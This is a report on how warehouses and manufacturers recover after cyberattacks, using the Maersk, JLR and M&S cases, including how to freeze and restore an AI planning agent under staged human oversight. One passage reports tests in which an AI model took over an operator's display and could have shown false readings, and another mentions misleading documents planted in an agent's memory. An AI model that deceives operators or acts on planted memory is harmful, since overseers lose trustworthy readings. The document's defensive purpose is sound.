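Suppose an unnecessary disconnection costs a distribution centre £200,000, and a timely one during a real attack prevents £10 million of damage. Disconnecting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. Most disconnections made near that level will prove unnecessary, as with switching to a fallback.

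A company can limit the cost of an attack by disconnecting only part of its network. JLR began by shutting down all its global systems, whereas Maersk shut down its container businesses' systems and six of its nine businesses kept working normally. It isn't clear from outside whether JLR could safely have done the same. A partial shutdown is possible only if the company separated its networks before the attack.

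Disconnecting the network early also cuts off refrigerator alarms, lorry positions and suppliers' delivery notices. A site can prepare by saving an hourly copy of its stock, open orders and expected deliveries on a computer that the main network can't alter. Disconnecting industrial equipment requires more care than disconnecting office computers. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article on industrial attacks, cites official American guidance that the response to an attack must take account of physical safety, and warns that cutting power or disconnecting equipment can create its own hazard. At a cold store, someone should be ready to check temperatures with a thermometer before anyone disconnects the controllers.

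### Freezing automatic commitments

Disconnecting a warehouse's systems may not stop its AI planner, because an LLM agent running on an outside provider's computers can keep e-mailing carriers, and a supplier's system may keep filling a standing order. Staff therefore have to cancel the planner's access to ordering and payment systems, then tell suppliers, carriers and the bank to accept nothing from its accounts. They should do this by phone, since the intruder may control the e-mail.

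Deciding how much to freeze is difficult because an intruder can spend the company's money if the planner keeps ordering, but stopping all orders causes a shortage. The warehouse in the running example has a day of spare stock, so it can skip one evening's order without losing a sale. Skipping a second would lose it 100 sales. Staff therefore have a day to replace the planner's orders with a fixed order of 100 units, which is enough time only if the list of products and quantities already exists.

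Payments can usually wait longer than orders. An order for chilled food loses its value within days, but most suppliers can tolerate a two-day delay in payment.

### Running the essential flows by hand

Maersk's staff improvised with Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Gronholt-Pedersen's *Maersk Booking System Back In Action after Cyber Attack* (2017) reports that the company first took orders by hand, then began accepting them through INTTRA, an outside booking site, the day after the attack.

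According to Ti Insight, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that volume fell by only 20% during the ten-day rebuild and that staff handled the other 80% manually. A 20% drop for ten days would reduce a quarter's volume by about 2%. Wackett (2017) reports that the shipping line's third-quarter volume was 2.5% lower than a year earlier, so the 20% figure is plausible. The claim about manual work is harder to check because electronic bookings resumed within days.

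Paperwork caused much of the disruption at Maersk after the Petya ransomware attack. According to Maritime Professional's *Maersk*, the company could still load ships, but it couldn't easily produce arrival notices or obtain customs clearance, and some ports became congested. According to Port Economics Management's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, some terminals needed extra storage space for export containers because they couldn't look up the bookings. A company's list of essential flows should therefore include both goods and the documents needed to release them.

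M&S kept its shops supplied, and its food sales rose by 7.8% in the half-year that included the attack, but the food division's profit margin fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. On sales of about £4.5 billion, that fall equals roughly £140 million, of which a new packaging charge accounts for £24.5 million. M&S blames most of the decline on the waste and price cuts that followed when staff allocated stock by hand. The company accepted this waste and discounting to protect availability and its suppliers.

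Manual allocation can waste food. If staff at the hypothetical grocery distribution centre divide 20,000 chilled cases equally among 60 shops each day, each shop receives about 333. A shop that sells 200 has 133 left over, while one that could sell 466 runs out. Using a printed list of each shop's usual share would avoid most of this, though it would miss changes in demand. Managers would still have to decide whether to risk sending too little chilled food and losing sales, or sending too much and wasting it. Surplus tinned food is less of a problem because it can stay on the shelf.

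Suppliers also have to survive the stoppage. JLR (2025) said in October that it had set up a help desk for them and paid outstanding invoices manually, then introduced a scheme that could pay them up to 120 days sooner than usual.

### Rebuilding logins and core systems

A restored application is of little use until the company has also restored the system that controls who can log in. Maersk used Microsoft's Active Directory for this, running on about 150 servers called domain controllers. The servers copied their data to one another so that each could act as a backup for the rest, but NotPetya wiped all those that were online. Bekker (2018), quoting Wired, describes how administrators phoned data centres around the world until they found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked the server offline before the attack.

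Maersk needed nine days to recover Active Directory. Deuby, whose employer sells Active Directory recovery software, quotes Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, as saying that companies should aim for 24 hours because they can't repair anything else without it. Maersk's 150 copies of the directory protected it if one server broke, but they could all fail from the same cause. With an offline copy that had its own login, Maersk would not have had to rely on luck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025) reports that some systems escaped, including Maersk's mainframes and main data storage, so the company could recover from backups.

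Choosing which backup to restore is difficult when an intruder may have been inside the system for weeks. Last night's copy contains the latest orders but may also contain a user account the intruder set up. A copy from last month is safer, but staff have to re-enter a month of records from invoices and shop tills. One compromise is to restore the programs and user accounts from the old copy and the business data from the new one, then treat that data as suspect until somebody has counted the stock.

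To recover an AI planning system, the team also has to restore the trained model, the agent's written instructions, its saved memory and the table of spending limits, and compare each with an offline copy. The agent's memory may still hold a misleading document that arrived before the attack was discovered. If nobody can tell when the document arrived, it is safest to start with an empty memory.

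The company also has to decide what to restart first. Maersk restored the core systems for shipping and terminals before applications with no direct effect on customers, according to *Maersk Expects Client Business Back to Normal by Monday* (Haun, 2017). JLR restarted its factories in roughly the order a car is built, beginning with engines, batteries, metal pressing, body and paint shops and parts logistics. Vehicle lines in Slovakia and Solihull followed the same week.

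Announcing a restart date too early passes the disruption on to suppliers. On 23 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended the production pause to 1 October, but the first sites did not reopen until 8 October. A supplier that treated the first date as firm would have had staff and parts ready a week too soon. Suppliers can plan better with a range of dates and a quantity for the first week.

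### Reconciling records with physical counts

After the computers return, the stock record may still be wrong because of false entries, missed deliveries or mistakes made on paper. Comparing the record with the shelf reveals a gap but not its cause. A third figure helps, which staff can calculate from sources outside the warehouse software:

rebuilt stock = last verified count + deliveries on suppliers' notes − sales on shop tills

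In the running example, suppose a verified count showed 200 units on the first morning, and an intruder then added 20 false sales a day for five days. The suppliers' notes show 472 units delivered since the count and the tills show 500 sold, so the rebuilt figure is 172 units. The shelf also holds 172, but the record lists 72, so the record is false. If the record and the rebuilt figure agreed and the shelf held less, staff should suspect theft, damage or a short delivery instead.

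Nobody can count goods in transit, so staff should ask each supplier for its list of open orders and compare it with the company's. They also have to add every order placed by phone during the outage to the company's list. Otherwise the planner will order the same goods again, as planner A did when its report of goods in transit went blank.

Counting 10,000 products at three minutes each takes 500 hours, and the company may want to reopen sooner. If a random sample of 300 products all match their records, it is unlikely that more than about 1% of all the records are wrong. But if an intruder changed the records of only ten expensive products, the sample has almost a three-in-four chance of missing all ten. Staff should therefore count every expensive or perishable product and sample the rest. The planner can restart with the verified products while the count continues.

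#### Running machines with doubtful records

Sometimes the equipment keeps working throughout an attack and the goods look fine, but nobody can show that the goods are safe to sell. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory with a lorry waiting outside and inspection records that an intruder could have changed. The article draws on laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, in which an AI model found a way to take over an operator's display and raised the possibility of showing false readings. A person approved every action with a physical effect, and the tests didn't show that false readings had fooled anyone.

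The grocery distribution centre could face the same problem if someone altered its cold store's temperature log at an unknown time in the past day. The 60,000 chilled cases in the store and the 20,000 that left during that day would all be in doubt. The centre would have to hold its own stock and tell the shops. If it has four equal cold rooms and can show that the intruder reached only one, the number in doubt falls from 80,000 to 20,000. It would need reliable records of which room each case was in, and those should not come from the same software as the temperature log.

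Before releasing the food, the centre needs evidence that the intruder couldn't edit, such as a sealed temperature recorder inside a pallet or a laboratory test. A current thermometer reading is weaker evidence, because the food may have warmed up and cooled down again. Eurasia Review recommends that buyers and suppliers agree in advance which lots to quarantine, which records to keep and who may release the goods. That person should not also be responsible for the day's shipments. If the evidence is unclear, the centre should keep holding the food despite the expense, because spoiled food could make customers ill.

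### Clearing the backlog

Terminals can reopen after an attack before their output returns to normal. Three days after NotPetya struck, APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017) listed six ports where Maersk's terminal business was working again, but with reduced productivity. One of its Rotterdam terminals was still badly affected.

If shops need 50,000 cases a day and the distribution centre ships nothing for three days, the backlog is 150,000 cases. If the centre can handle 60,000 cases a day, it can clear only 10,000 of the backlog daily, which takes 15 days. But shops may no longer want some of the delayed orders, such as bread that was due on Monday and would arrive on Thursday. If they confirm that they no longer want 90,000 of the cases, the backlog falls to 60,000 and takes six days to clear. Asking them takes time, but sending every old order would use lorry space for food that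 shops can't sell.

Some stored orders may also be duplicates. Electronic bookings customers made after the attack on Maersk remained in storage, and the company planned to confirm them early the next week, according to Marine Link's *Maersk* (2017). Customers who received no reply might reasonably have booked again through another channel. Staff should match stored orders against manual ones before releasing either.

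Some goods in the backlog arrive too late. M&S had to clear excess seasonal clothing, mostly in the second half of its financial year, and in May 2026 it said the attack's effect on availability was only then tapering off. A company that stops measuring the damage once its computers are working again will miss costs like these.

### Correcting the contaminated history

An attack can also distort a learned planner's later forecasts, because it becomes part of the history the planner uses. Some of that history may be false, such as invented sales. Even accurate records can mislead, since a closed website records no sales however many people want to buy.

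Online clothing sales at M&S were 58.5% lower than a year earlier in the first quarter of its 2025–26 financial year and 29.7% lower in the second, then 1.0% and 6.1% higher in the next two. If normal first-quarter sales are 100, sales in the year of the attack were 41.5. A planning system that forecasts similar sales for the next year will order far too little stock. If sales then return to 100, that is growth of 141%, and a system that projects the same growth again will forecast 241 for the year after. The same drop in the data can therefore cause a shortage and later a large surplus. M&S has not reported such an error, and a well-designed forecast would resist it, but someone has to check that the forecast does.

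The measured fall in sales also depends on which record is used. From October to December 2025, JLR's wholesale deliveries fell by 43.3% and its retail sales by 25.1%, according to JLR (2026). Neither figure measures customer demand, because supply was short and the company was ending its older Jaguar models.

A shorter data window drops the days of an attack sooner, but those days distort the results more while they are in it. Ten days of zero sales reduce a 90-day average from 100 units to 89 and a five-day average to zero. A company that retrains every 45 days on the latest 90 days of data, as Alibaba aims to, would include a short attack in two rounds of retraining unless it removed the affected days.

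Correcting the records starts with marking the affected period for each product. The period begins on the last date when independent evidence confirmed the records, which may be well before the alarm. It ends when stock and service are back to normal, not when the software restarts. Staff should keep the original records and correct a copy, so that investigators can still examine the evidence and staff can reverse mistakes.

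Each marked day then needs one of these treatments:

| What happened | What to do with the record |
|---|---|
| Sales figures are false, but the tills are reliable | Replace them with the till figures |
| The shop or website was closed for a few days | Treat the days as missing, not as zero |
| The closure lasted for weeks or covered a season | Estimate the missing demand |
| The company sold off surplus stock cheaply | Keep the sales, but mark the price cut |
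| Deliveries were late because of the attack | Leave them out of the estimate of normal delivery time |

Leaving days out is safest for a short gap because it adds no guesses, but it works badly for a long one. A planner that learns the Christmas pattern from only two Decembers loses half its evidence if staff delete one. For a long gap, staff can instead estimate the missing sales from places the attack didn't reach. If a product normally sells 100 units a day in the affected shops, and sales in the other shops were 5% above normal, the estimate is 105 units a day. Nearby shops make a poor comparison, since customers may have gone there instead. The company should run its forecast with and without the estimate, and have a person check any product for which the two results differ widely.

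Correcting the records doesn't repair a model trained on the corrupted ones. The team has to restore a version of the model from before the affected period or train a new one on the corrected history. Automatic retraining should stay off until then.

### Checking the first plan by hand

The running example shows what can happen if the company skips this work. Suppose the warehouse ships and orders nothing for five days, while its last deliveries arrive. On day six, customers return and buy 100 units, which leaves 300 on the shelf. The planner averages that day's sales with four days of zero sales, so it forecasts 20 units a day and sets its target at 80. It orders nothing that evening or the next. The warehouse has nothing to sell on day ten because the first delivery can't arrive until day 11.

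If the planner had ignored the five days of zeros, it would have forecast 100 units a day, ordered 100 on day six and missed no sales. The earlier minimum order of 85 units would also have prevented the shortage. But an attack may have changed the order limits too, or staff may have lifted them to deal with the backlog, so a person needs to check the first plan.

The reviewer can compare the plan with the last good one to find orders that are zero, unusually large or addressed to a new supplier, without recalculating every order. For those products, the reviewer can check the demand forecast, the stock count and the goods on the way against figures from outside the planner. The reviewer should also check a few randomly chosen products with normal-looking orders, because those orders can still be wrong if two errors cancel out.

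### Returning authority in steps

The steps are much like those of the live trial. The planner first calculates orders while staff place their own, then recommends orders for staff to approve, then places orders for a small group of products within tight limits, and finally returns to its normal limits. When deliveries take three days, a week is a reasonable minimum for each step because it leaves time for the orders to arrive.

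If the company restores automated planning too quickly, it may return control to a planner that an intruder can still reach, or one that works from history still containing errors. Delay prolongs the costs of manual work, which at M&S included food waste. The company can start with products that have reliable stock counts and short delivery times, but it should leave seasonal products until last, since their history is the hardest to repair and a mistake may not show until the season is over.

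Staff will have acquired temporary logins, higher approval limits and private message groups during the emergency. The company should withdraw these step by step as the planner takes over the work, or people will still be able to place orders that no system checks.
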